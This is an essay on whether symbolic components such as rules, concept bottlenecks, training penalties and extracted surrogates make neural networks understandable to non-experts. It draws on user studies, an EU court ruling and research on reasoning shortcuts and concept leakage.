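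One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. Seeing the $350,000 weight did not help people correct the mistake. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model estimated $1.48 million on average, closer to the wrong price than any other group.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the procedure played a part, along with the distraction of the extra numbers, because participants had to guess the model's answer before giving their own. Those who could see the weights guessed accurately and then seem to have stayed close to that figure. Those who couldn't see them apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and ended up with a better estimate of the price.

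The later experiments fit this account:

- In the second, 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the results were much the same.
- In the third, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Visible weights then did no harm.
- In the fourth, 800 people skipped the guessing step. Visible weights did harm again, except when a warning pointed out the unusual apartments.

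The harm therefore depends on how people work with the model, and designers can avoid it. But visible weights did not make people better at catching the model's mistakes in any of the four experiments. The warning helped them do so, whether or not they could see the weights. Designers can only add such a warning if part of the system can detect unusual cases.

Seeing the model's weights no longer helped people even to predict its output when there were eight of them. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups at this task. People's statements about the model also did not reliably match their behaviour. In the first experiment, those who saw the simple model with its weights expressed more confidence in its predictions but followed them no more closely. In the second, they did not express more confidence.

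The model in these experiments contained no rules and no named concepts beyond its inputs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found no improvement in catching errors, though it is not a replication, since its participants saw written explanations instead of weights.

### Rule-based and learned partners in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players have to interpret each other's actions. In the two-player version, the partners try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see her partner's cards but not her own. The players can communicate only through a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. A player has to work out why her partner gave a particular hint and not another.

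In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play had learned by trial and error over many games, using a training method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The teams' scores did not differ significantly between the two partners, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and said they trusted it more and understood it better.

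Some participants preferred SmartBot even though they scored well with Other-Play. Three players each reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant, whose hints Other-Play failed to act on, complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

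This is weaker evidence for symbolic systems than it looks, because participants never saw SmartBot's rules and judged both partners by their moves. The strong dislike of Other-Play also came mainly from experienced players. The ten less experienced players, who are the closest this study has to non-experts, scored the two partners about the same in the ratings after each game.

Four years later, the same group ran a much larger experiment in which 241 people each played with two partners from a pool of eight (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). This time SmartBot and Other-Play got similar teamwork ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to learned partners trained with off-belief learning, so people evidently don't prefer rule-based partners as such. The most basic version of this method produces a partner that acts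 only on what the cards and hints show, without relying on any private code.

The team's score again only weakly predicted what people thought of their partner. Its correlation with the teamwork rating was 0.20, excluding one partner that moved at random. Moves that looked senseless seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI should have known that the card was unplayable.

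Partners that more often discarded a card they should have known was playable also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues calculate that one extra percentage point of such discards would lower a partner's rating by 9 points out of 35. That number is hard to take literally, because only the random partner made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

In the two studies, players only rated how well they understood their partners, and nobody tested whether they could predict the next move, so the ratings don't prove understanding. Still, people seem to want a partner whose moves make sense to them at the time. Hand-written rules can produce such moves, and so can the right kind of training.

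### What people affected by a decision are owed

A small supplier whose invoices a system flags as fraud does not get to accept or overrule that decision, and neither does someone whom a bank's software has turned down. A good explanation may well lower their trust in the system, for instance by revealing that it used an outdated address.

EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer a poor credit rating. The customer invoked this law, and the case, C-203/22, went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation of such a decision must enable the person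 to understand and challenge it.

The customer should learn which personal data the company used and how they affected the rating. Saying how different data would have changed the result can also help, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. In paragraph 59 of the judgment, which the blog post *Why Algorithmic Transparency Matters* (2025) quotes, the court rejected both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step as explanations, because neither is concise and intelligible.

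A credit scoring company doesn't have to publish its algorithm, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If the company wants to protect trade secrets, it can give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The ruling weakens one simple argument for symbolic components. A company that gave a rejected customer a list of 200 rules would probably fail the court's test, just as it would with a formula, because the list is also a detailed description of the steps in a decision. A short statement about the rules that mattered in the customer's case would do better. But a company can also find out what would have changed the result by running the system again with different data, and that works for a neural network too.

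Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to request an explanation when a decision that seriously affects them is based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or lending. The explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends, to as late as December 2027.

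## The case for symbolic structure and the ways of adding it

To conclude that symbolic components make large neural networks understandable to non-experts, supporters need five premises:

1. The network is opaque because its parts have no names.
2. The symbolic component determines the behaviour that matters.
3. Its symbols mean what their names say.
4. Non-experts can read its rules.
5. Reading the rules improves what people do, such as predicting the system or catching its errors.

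A symbolic rule might stop an email if it asks for a password and the address does not match. An employee learns little from the rule if a network makes the real decision and the rule only describes the usual outcome. The rule misleads her if every message containing the word "account" meets the condition "asks for a password". It also doesn't help her if she can't understand it, or if she understands it but catches no more fraud than before.

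Only the first of the argument's five premises is unnecessary. Even if most neurons have meanings that people can put into words, a symbolic component could leave people with far less to read.

### Who makes the argument

The hope that symbolic structure will make AI understandable is older than today's neural networks. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) describes MYCIN, an early medical program built from hand-written rules, which could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. Such programs were easy to trace but worked poorly in messy, complicated situations, and neural networks replaced them.

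Artur d'Avila Garcez, a long-standing advocate of neuro-symbolic AI, comes closest to defending the whole argument. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Benedikt Wagner and d'Avila Garcez propose that people question a trained network in formal logic. A user might test the statement that any two people with the same risk get the same result, whatever group they belong to. The software calculates how well the network satisfies the statement. If the network doesn't satisfy it well enough, the user adds the statement as a constraint and trains the network further. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez want explanations to serve non-experts too, but they consider ordinary language too ambiguous. They admit that logic may be a barrier and suggest software that helps people formulate their questions. But that software would have to translate everyday language into logic, which would bring back some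 of the ambiguity they wanted to avoid.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) makes a more limited claim. Kambhampati and colleagues argue only that people need symbols to communicate with AI systems, because exchanging raw images or recordings of behaviour would be exhausting. They leave open whether the systems need symbols for their own reasoning. The symbols should come from the users' vocabulary, since abstractions that a system forms for its own purposes may mean nothing to people. They expect software to detect these concepts wrongly at times and the list of concepts to be usually incomplete. The decision-making in their design can stay entirely neural, so their argument doesn't require symbols to determine the system's behaviour, but their explanations only approximate that behaviour.

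Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wanted to replace opaque models instead of adding anything to them. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A list of three rules did about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

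share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point, which keeps the list short.

This is strong evidence that some opaque systems are unnecessary, but it is less informative about large neural networks. Age and earlier offences had names before any learning began, and Rudin's claim that simple models rarely lose accuracy is mainly about data of this kind. The email filter first needs a component that decides whether a message "asks for a password", and that component is usually a network. COMPAS, by contrast, is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thought it would be interpretable if the company published it.

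The most careful recent version of this argument comes from Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, which grew out of a French research workshop in October 2026. They write that neuro-symbolic models can "typically be regarded as interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning has limited complexity and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. Neither condition concerns what the reader knows, so a system could meet both and still be unreadable to someone who has never seen logical notation.

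Engineers are now building systems based on this argument. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (November 2026) describes a project that will inspect welds at a Pennsylvania manufacturer. A neural network will look for defects, and a knowledge graph (a web of connected facts) will link each defect to likely causes. For example, if the network finds small holes in a weld, the system can trace them to an electrode that moved too fast and suggest a correction for the welder to check. The project has no results yet. Its users won't be AI experts, but like clinicians, they can check a stated cause against what they know.

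### Why rules are not readable as such

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that no type of model is inherently readable, including rule systems, decision trees and weighted sums. He argued that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed to follow one decision. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions before each answer can contain 1,023 questions in total. An employee could follow the ten that applied to one email but couldn't keep the whole tree in mind.

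Even a short list can mislead. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) examines lists in which the first matching rule decides. An email filter of this type might have four rules:

1. If the sender is in the address book, let the email through.
2. Otherwise, if it asks for a password and the address does not match, stop it.
3. Otherwise, if it asks for a password and contains a link, stop it.
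4. Otherwise, let it through.

Suppose an unknown sender asks for a password, includes a link and writes from an address that does not match. Rule 2 stops the email because of the password request and the mismatched address. An employee who reads only that rule might not realize that the same email would get through if the sender were in the address book, or that the mismatch made no difference here because rule 3 would have stopped the email anyway. To understand the decision, the employee also has to read the rules before and after rule 2.

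Symbols may still be useful despite Lipton's objection, but supporters have to test each system on readers, because the presence of rules is not evidence that anyone can read them. Supporters rarely run such tests. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, and found few experiments with human participants.

Most neuro-symbolic systems are also far less open than a filter with four rules. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded 191 studies by how much of each system a person could read. In 74 of them, people could read neither what the network passed to the symbolic part nor how the system reached its decision. In another 110, they could read both only partly. The remaining seven were more open. Other graders might draw the lines differently, but the result fits the variety of designs, since how much a person can read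 depends on where the designers put the symbols.

### A network that feeds a symbolic layer

The most direct design uses a network to recognise things and explicit rules to derive what follows from them. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language of the same name that does this with probabilities. Its standard demonstration adds two handwritten digits. For each image, the network gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A one-line rule then defines the answer as the sum of the two digits.

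Suppose the network gives image A a probability of 0.8 for being a 1 and 0.2 for being a 2. For image B, it gives 0.3 for a 1 and 0.7 for a 2. Four combinations are possible:

| Image A | Image B | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

Two of them add up to 3, so the probability of that answer is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

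The rule also helps to train the network. If the correct sum is 3, DeepProbLog calculates how much each digit's probability contributes to that answer. Raising the probability that A is a 1 by 0.01 would raise the probability of a sum of 3 from 0.62 to 0.627, while raising the probability that A is a 2 by the same amount would raise it to 0.623. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading A as a 1. The network learns to recognise digits even though the training examples give only the sums. DeepProbLog can then add longer numbers without more training.

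A reader sees the rule and the probabilities that go into it. The second premise seems to hold, because the symbolic part fully determines the sum once the network has supplied its probabilities. But if "the behaviour that matters" means the system's errors, the network still determines it, because every mistake comes from misreading an image and the rule does not show when that will happen. Manhaeve and colleagues describe each side as treating the other as a black box. Nobody labels the digits during training, so a system may also reach correct sums with symbols that do not match the digits they are named after, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

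Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, they argue that the network in such systems remains opaque and that its interactions with the symbolic part make the whole even harder to understand. But they also use the division between the two parts to explain the system's decisions. In one example, the system decides whether the handwritten binary number 000 is greater than 101. The answer is no. Their method first explains the symbolic step and finds that two of the six digits, the first of each number, are enough to determine the answer. A three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3, and one that starts with 1 is at least 4, so the remaining digits can't change the answer.

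Their method then explains why the network read those two digits as 0 and 1 by identifying a set of pixels. Any image that shares those pixels is guaranteed to get the same reading, though in harder cases the guarantee covers only images close to the original. A lay reader would probably find the first half of this explanation useful, because it reduces six images to two, but the second half is no easier to read than a heatmap.

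### Named concepts and a weighted sum

A concept bottleneck model also passes named items to a second stage, but the second stage learns how to combine them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into concepts and f computes the answer from those concepts alone. Developers supply both the correct concepts and the correct answers during training.

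An email filter built this way might learn the following formula, in which each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 3 × (asks for a password) + 2 × (address does not match) − 4 × (sender is in the address book) − 4

The filter converts the score into a probability of fraud, 1 / (1 + e^−score), and stops the email if the probability is above 0.5. Suppose an unknown sender with a mismatched address writes, "Please confirm the phrase you use to sign in." The network does not recognise this as a request for a password. The score is 2 − 4 = −2, the probability is 0.12, and the email gets through. An employee who looks at the three concepts notices the mistake and changes the first one from 0 to 1. The score becomes 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, the probability rises to 0.73, and the filter stops the email. Researchers call such a change an intervention.

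Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, models graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-point scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. In the second, models identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays, with a typical error of 0.42 points compared with 0.44. They were slightly worse on the birds, misidentifying about 20% of the photographs compared with 17.5%. Correcting just two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error to about 0.3. But a computer made those corrections using the right answers from the dataset, so user studies are needed to show how well people can do this.

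The concepts determine the answer in these models, so the second premise holds better than in most designs. However, named concepts don't guarantee a readable rule. The x-ray model used another small neural network to combine its ten concepts. The bird model used a weighted sum, but 112 attributes for each of 200 species make 22,400 weights. A birdwatcher could check whether the model had got the wing colour right, but she couldn't read through the formula that predicted the species from the attributes.

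Interventions can also make a model's answers worse. Koh and colleagues trained some models to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. When λ was very small, the x-ray model learned its own version of the concepts, which gave better answers. Replacing its concept values with the true ones then slightly increased its error, so a radiologist who accurately corrected the concepts would have made the model's grades slightly worse.

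Another weakness appears when the list of concepts is incomplete, as Kambhampati and colleagues expect it usually will be. The model then ignores whatever the concepts miss, unless the developer adds a direct connection from the input to the answer. With that connection, the concepts alone no longer determine the answer. Suppose the connection subtracts 3 from the score of the email above. The employee's correction now moves the score from −5 to −2, and the email still gets through. Koh and colleagues point out that the direct connection may also carry information about the concept the user is trying to change.

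The alternative is to look for the concepts in an ordinary network after training. When Koh and colleagues tried this with the birds, they got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models. They also saw no clear way to change one concept alone in such a network, so even detecting a concept accurately would do little to show that the answer depended on it.

### Logic as a training penalty

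Developers can also use logic only while the network is learning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a penalty to the ordinary training error whenever the outputs are likely to break a rule. The penalty is proportional to

−ln P(the outputs satisfy the rule)

Suppose a filter must give each email exactly one of two labels, and it gives "fraud" a probability of 0.9 and "legitimate" a probability of 0.6. If the two labels are independent, exactly one applies with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the penalty is 0.87. If training lowers the second probability to 0.1, the probability of satisfying the rule rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

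Penalising a network during training for breaking a rule can greatly change its behaviour. Xu and colleagues trained one network to find the shortest route through a small grid, and the penalty raised the share of its answers that were connected routes between the right points from 7% to 70%. Another network had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi, and the share of its answers that were valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%. Even with the penalty, 30% of the routes and 45% of the rankings broke the rules. Other systems may do better, because Xu and colleagues deliberately chose hard rules and simple networks.

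The second premise fails for this design. The rule influences the weights during training, but the trained network computes its answers in the same way as any other network. It has no step that applies the rule and nothing a reader could inspect. Marra and colleagues draw the same distinction and prefer an explicit symbolic part because people can still see it when the system makes a decision.

A company could publish the rule it used in training, and customers might find that reassuring, but a customer who relied on "every route is connected" would be wrong about three routes in ten. Of all the designs, this one is the most likely to mislead people with a readable rule, because the rule describes what the developers wanted the network to do.

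The proposal by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez partly avoids this problem, since users can keep querying the network after training. Each query measures how far the network satisfies a statement, which is more useful than a promise that it does. However, it doesn't show users how the network reached any particular decision.

### Rules extracted from a trained network

Sawant and Krejčí describe neuro-symbolic AI as a way to translate a network's representations into precise, executable rules. If the original network still produces the outputs, the extracted rules are only a surrogate. Researchers measure the surrogate's fidelity, the share of cases in which its output matches the network's.

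A surrogate can have a fidelity of 95% and still explain very little. Suppose a network sorts 10,000 emails and stops 500 of them. A surrogate with the single rule "let everything through" agrees with the network on the other 9,500, so its fidelity is 95%. But it doesn't explain any of the 500 decisions to stop an email, which are the ones people would ask about, including those that sent the small supplier's invoices to the fraud folder.

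Suppose the network sorts 500 of the 10,000 emails wrongly. A surrogate that sorts every email correctly also has a fidelity of 95%, and it differs from the network on exactly those 500. Someone who read the surrogate's rules to check the network would find none of the network's errors. A useful report would therefore give fidelity separately for the stopped emails and for the emails the network sorts wrongly.

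Rudin argued that even a surrogate that always matches a model's output may do so for different reasons. Her example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly accurately with a rule based on race, which the model doesn't use. A defendant who read that rule would get a false account of the decision. Rudin suggested calling such rules summaries of a model's predictions, since they don't explain how the model computes them.

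For some systems, even the imitation becomes poor as the task grows. NeSyFOLD, a method by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, extracts rules from networks that classify images. It treats each detector in a late layer of the network as either on or off and learns rules from the resulting table. It then names the detectors after the objects they respond to. A rule might state that a picture shows a bathroom if it contains a bathtub and no bed, unless some exception applies. These are the results for the better of two versions:

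| Task | Fidelity | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy with the rules | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 93% | 97% | 92% | 12 |
| 5 kinds of room | 70% | 85% | 67% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 49% | 70% | 44% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 85% | 98% | 85% | 99 |

Much of the loss comes from reducing each detector to on or off. With ten kinds of room, the rules give a different answer from the network about half the time, and a reader has to work through 65 conditions to follow them.

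Besides using the rules as a surrogate, Padalkar and colleagues remove the last layers of the network and let the rules make the decision. The network then feeds a symbolic layer, so the second premise holds again. Accuracy drops by five percentage points for two kinds of room and by 26 for ten (the difference between the two accuracy columns).

Kambhampati and colleagues describe a surrogate that can report when it has failed to explain a decision. When a user asks why a system chose one plan over another, the software samples the opaque system's behaviour and uses the results to build the relevant part of a symbolic model in the user's own concepts. For example, it might find that an action only works under a certain condition. It also estimates how certain each finding is. If no combination of the user's concepts accounts for the choice, the software reports that the vocabulary may be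 missing a concept. A non-expert would often find that report more useful than a rule that fits 95% of other cases.

### Networks that write programs or call solvers

In many current systems, a language model relies on ordinary software for part of the work. It may write a program, pass a problem to a solver (software that searches for a solution meeting stated conditions), or submit a proof to a proof checker, which tests whether every step follows. Marra and colleagues consider such tools central to today's leading models, both when the models are used and as a source of training signals. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical olympiad problems, which combines a neural network with formal verification.

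Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant whether a supplier has charged the company twice. The model writes a short program that looks for two invoices with the same number. The program finds none, so the assistant answers no. The employee, or a colleague who can read code, can see that the program compares only invoice numbers. This is useful to know because the program would miss a bill sent twice under different numbers. But the program doesn't show why the model wrote it to compare numbers instead of dates and amounts.

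The second premise therefore holds for the calculation but not for the choice of calculation, which is where the mistake lies in this example. If the model writes the final reply itself, it could also misreport the program's result, so a careful designer would show that result directly.

A solver can produce a correct answer without making the process readable. Marra and colleagues note that some solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, far more than any person could follow. A user can often check that the solution meets the conditions, but the search that produced it would be as unreadable as a neural network.

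Proof checkers are useful because nobody has to read the whole proof. If the checker accepts it, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People still have to read the formal statement of what the system proved, since a language model might translate the question wrongly and prove something else. That statement may be only a few lines long, but it is in a notation non-experts can't read.

### Benefits that need no reader

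Some of the best evidence for symbolic components concerns accuracy and the amount of training data needed, rather than legibility. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, and it reached 78% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 98% when they added the unlabelled images and penalised any output that did not correspond to exactly one digit. Koh and colleagues found that one kind of bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match an ordinary network. They also trained bird models on photographs in which each species always had the same type of background, then tested them with the backgrounds switched. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the bottleneck models 48 to 50%, because they relied less on the background.

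These are good reasons to use symbols, but they would hold even if nobody looked at a concept or a rule, so they are not evidence that symbols help non-experts understand a network.

Symbolic rules can also provide guarantees. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a system to follow a rule, as a training penalty does, and enforcing it. In an approach called shielding, a separate layer checks each action the network proposes and blocks or repairs any that breaks the rule. For example, a company might let a network approve invoices but add a rule that no money goes to a new bank account until an employee has phoned the supplier, which protects the supplier even if she doesn't know about the rule.

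Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the information the rule receives. If invoices arrive as scans, a network has to read the account number first. Suppose it misreads one altered number in 200 as the old one. The software then applies the rule correctly but still lets that payment through. Full guarantees can also take too much computation. In those cases, Marra and colleagues suggest settling for limits on the probability of a violation, or for guarantees that cover only some components or operating conditions.

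A guarantee can give a non-expert a little understanding if someone explains it in plain words. The supplier can understand that the company never pays a new account without a phone call, and can predict what will happen if she changes banks. But she has to trust the engineers that the software enforces this guarantee, and it won't help her find out why her invoices keep going to the fraud folder.

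## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his own field in a paper called "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He wrote that programmers would name the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then assume that the program understood something. He called such names wishful mnemonics. The name doesn't change the steps the computer runs, and McDermott suggested trying a meaningless one like G0034 to see whether anyone still believed the program understood anything.

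The programmers McDermott described had at least written the procedures they named. In a neuro-symbolic email filter, the developer names a symbol "asks for a password", but a network learns from examples when to turn it on, and the developer may never check which messages activate it.

### A car that takes pedestrians for red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on reasoning shortcuts, one source of misnamed symbols. A model takes a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies its rules and answers correctly even though the meanings of its symbols do not match their names.

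The main example from Marra and colleagues is a car that decides from dashcam images whether to stop. A programmer supplies the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". The training images are labeled with the correct action, but not with the lights or pedestrians they show. The network could therefore learn to switch on "red light" for both and never switch on "pedestrian", and the car would still stop correctly. But if an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights reused these symbols, it could fail to stop for pedestrians.

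| On the road | Symbol "red light" | Symbol "pedestrian" | Car should | Car does | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | on | off | stop | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | on | off | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | on | off | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

The ordinary car is right in all four situations, but the ambulance, which uses the same network with a correct new rule, drives at pedestrians.

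The ordinary car's explanations are already wrong, though. A passenger who asks why it stopped for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road will hear that there was a red light. Engineers can be misled too. If they use software to prove that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is on, the proof will succeed because "pedestrian" is never on.

This is only one of many possible shortcuts. Three of the four situations require the ordinary car to stop, and the network can describe each of them by any of the three symbol combinations that lead to stopping. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to describe the road that always give the right answer, and only one is intended. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight situations mean stop, so the number rises to 7⁷, or 823,543. These counts show how little the rule limits the network's choice of descriptions, but they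 don't measure how likely it is to learn a wrong one.

What the symbols mean matters to anyone who wants to read them or use them for something else, though Marconato and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers under the conditions the system was trained for.

### Why correct answers cannot reveal the fault

The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still gives the right answers, so training has no errors to correct and doesn't favour the intended meaning over the faulty one. Marconato and colleagues show that the fault can persist even with unlimited, error-free training data covering every combination of lights and pedestrians. Testing the car on new images similar to the training images won't reveal the fault either.

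Sometimes the faulty solution is much simpler than the intended one. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of the digit task used to demonstrate DeepProbLog. The network receives images of three handwritten digits, and the only requirement is that its labels for the first two add up to its label for the third. A network that labels every image 0 satisfies this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0.

In the original task, the network learns the correct total as a number. This helps a great deal, but a network trained on few examples can still misread the digits. Suppose it sees only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both totals right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the problem. The first means it must read the 5 as a 5, and therefore the 4 as a 4. The second means it must read the 3 as a 3, and therefore the 2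 as a 2.

Developers can also rule out shortcuts by requiring a more informative answer. Suppose the car had to report 0 for a clear road, 1 for a pedestrian, 2 for a red light and 3 for both. Each answer would fit only one combination of symbols, so a network that always answered correctly would have to get the symbols right.

Another option is to restrict the network so that it processes each digit separately and in the same way. This prevents it from swapping the two digits, which a network that processes both at once could do without changing the total. With enough examples, addition then has no shortcuts, because each digit gives a different total when added to itself. The restriction is not enough if the network only has to determine whether the total is odd or even. Two 0s and two 1s both have an even total, so a network that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere would never give a wrong answer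 on those digits.

### How hard it is to certify a task

Before training, a company may want to confirm that its rules leave no room for a shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that deciding this is coNP-complete. Once someone finds a shortcut, it is easy to check that the wrong meanings satisfy the rules, but certifying that a task has no shortcut requires excluding every alternative. No known method does this for all tasks without the work growing extremely fast with the number of symbols, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Ten symbols can trade names in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty symbols in about 2.4 quintillion.

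This describes the worst case. Many real sets of rules are small or have a structure that makes them easy to check, and Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that checks them and tried it on eight benchmark tasks. They also show why a casual check isn't enough. Suppose a system has three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, and its rules say only that the second image comes one step after the first and the third one step after the second, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks a rule, so an engineer who looks for pairs that have been swapped finds no problem. But shifting all three symbols by one step satisfies every rule.

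Their mathematical results mostly assume that each symbol has exactly one meaning and that no two symbols share a meaning, which would exclude the network that labels everything 0. The program can also run without that assumption. Either way, it examines the rules and not a trained network, so a task that fails the check may still produce a network whose symbols are correct.

### Values that carry more than their names

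A symbol in a concept bottleneck model can mislead even when it responds to the right thing. The concept values are usually probabilities, and the exact number can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes, which researchers call concept leakage.

Suppose an email filter has the single concept "asks for a password", and suppose that among messages that do ask for one, those with a link are usually fraudulent and those without are usually harmless. The filter has no concept for links. During training the network may learn to give a value of 0.95 to a password request with a link and 0.90 to one without. The second stage could then use the formula

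score = 40 × (asks for a password) − 37

The message with the link scores 1, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 0.73, so the filter stops it. The other message scores −1, for a probability of 0.27, and gets through. An employee sees "asks for a password: yes" for both messages and cannot tell why the filter treated them differently.

She may also cause an error by confirming something true. If she sets the value for the harmless message to exactly 1, because the message does ask for a password, its score rises to 3 and the filter blocks the message.

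Training encourages leakage whenever the list of concepts leaves out something useful, because encoding the missing information in the concept values lowers the error. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 prevents the network from using intermediate values to do this. But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, for example about a message that only hints at a password, and the network can still pass on extra information by giving a concept the wrong value.

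### How often this happens in trained models

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, measured how well the symbols in trained models matched their names. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and which is 1 for a perfect model. DeepProbLog had the correct rule from the start in each of three tasks, but no labels for the concepts:

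| Task | Score for the answers | Score for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Saying whether the sum of two digits is odd or even | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Sorting pictures of simple objects into three classes by a logical formula | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Addition served as a control, because it provably has no shortcuts in this set-up. In the other two tasks, a user who saw only the answers would have thought the system nearly perfect, even though most of its symbols were unreliable. The concept scores are also generous, because the researchers matched the learned symbols to the best-fitting names before scoring.

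They also tested models that had to learn the rule as well as the concepts. On the odd-or-even task, these models' concept scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.49, and the rules they learned were no better than chance when applied to the true digits. Many had merged different digits into one symbol, which is an easy way to solve the task because a network that calls every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 is always right.

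A further experiment showed that this can make a model fail on kinds of input left out of its training. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on pairs of digits but omitted every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The model scored 0.99 on new pairs of the kinds used in training and 0.01 on the omitted kind. A shortcut that would explain these scores is to reduce each digit to 0 or 1 and subtract the second from the first, which works for every pair in training but fails on the omitted kind.

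These figures don't measure how common shortcuts are in products, because the researchers picked two of the three tasks for allowing shortcuts, and the models had no labelled concepts. Marconato and colleagues say the frequency in real applications is hard to gauge, though they list many benchmark studies in which models trained in the standard way learned shortcuts. Developers of ordinary concept bottleneck models supply concept labels, and the bird models that Koh and colleagues trained got only about 3% of their concept values wrong.

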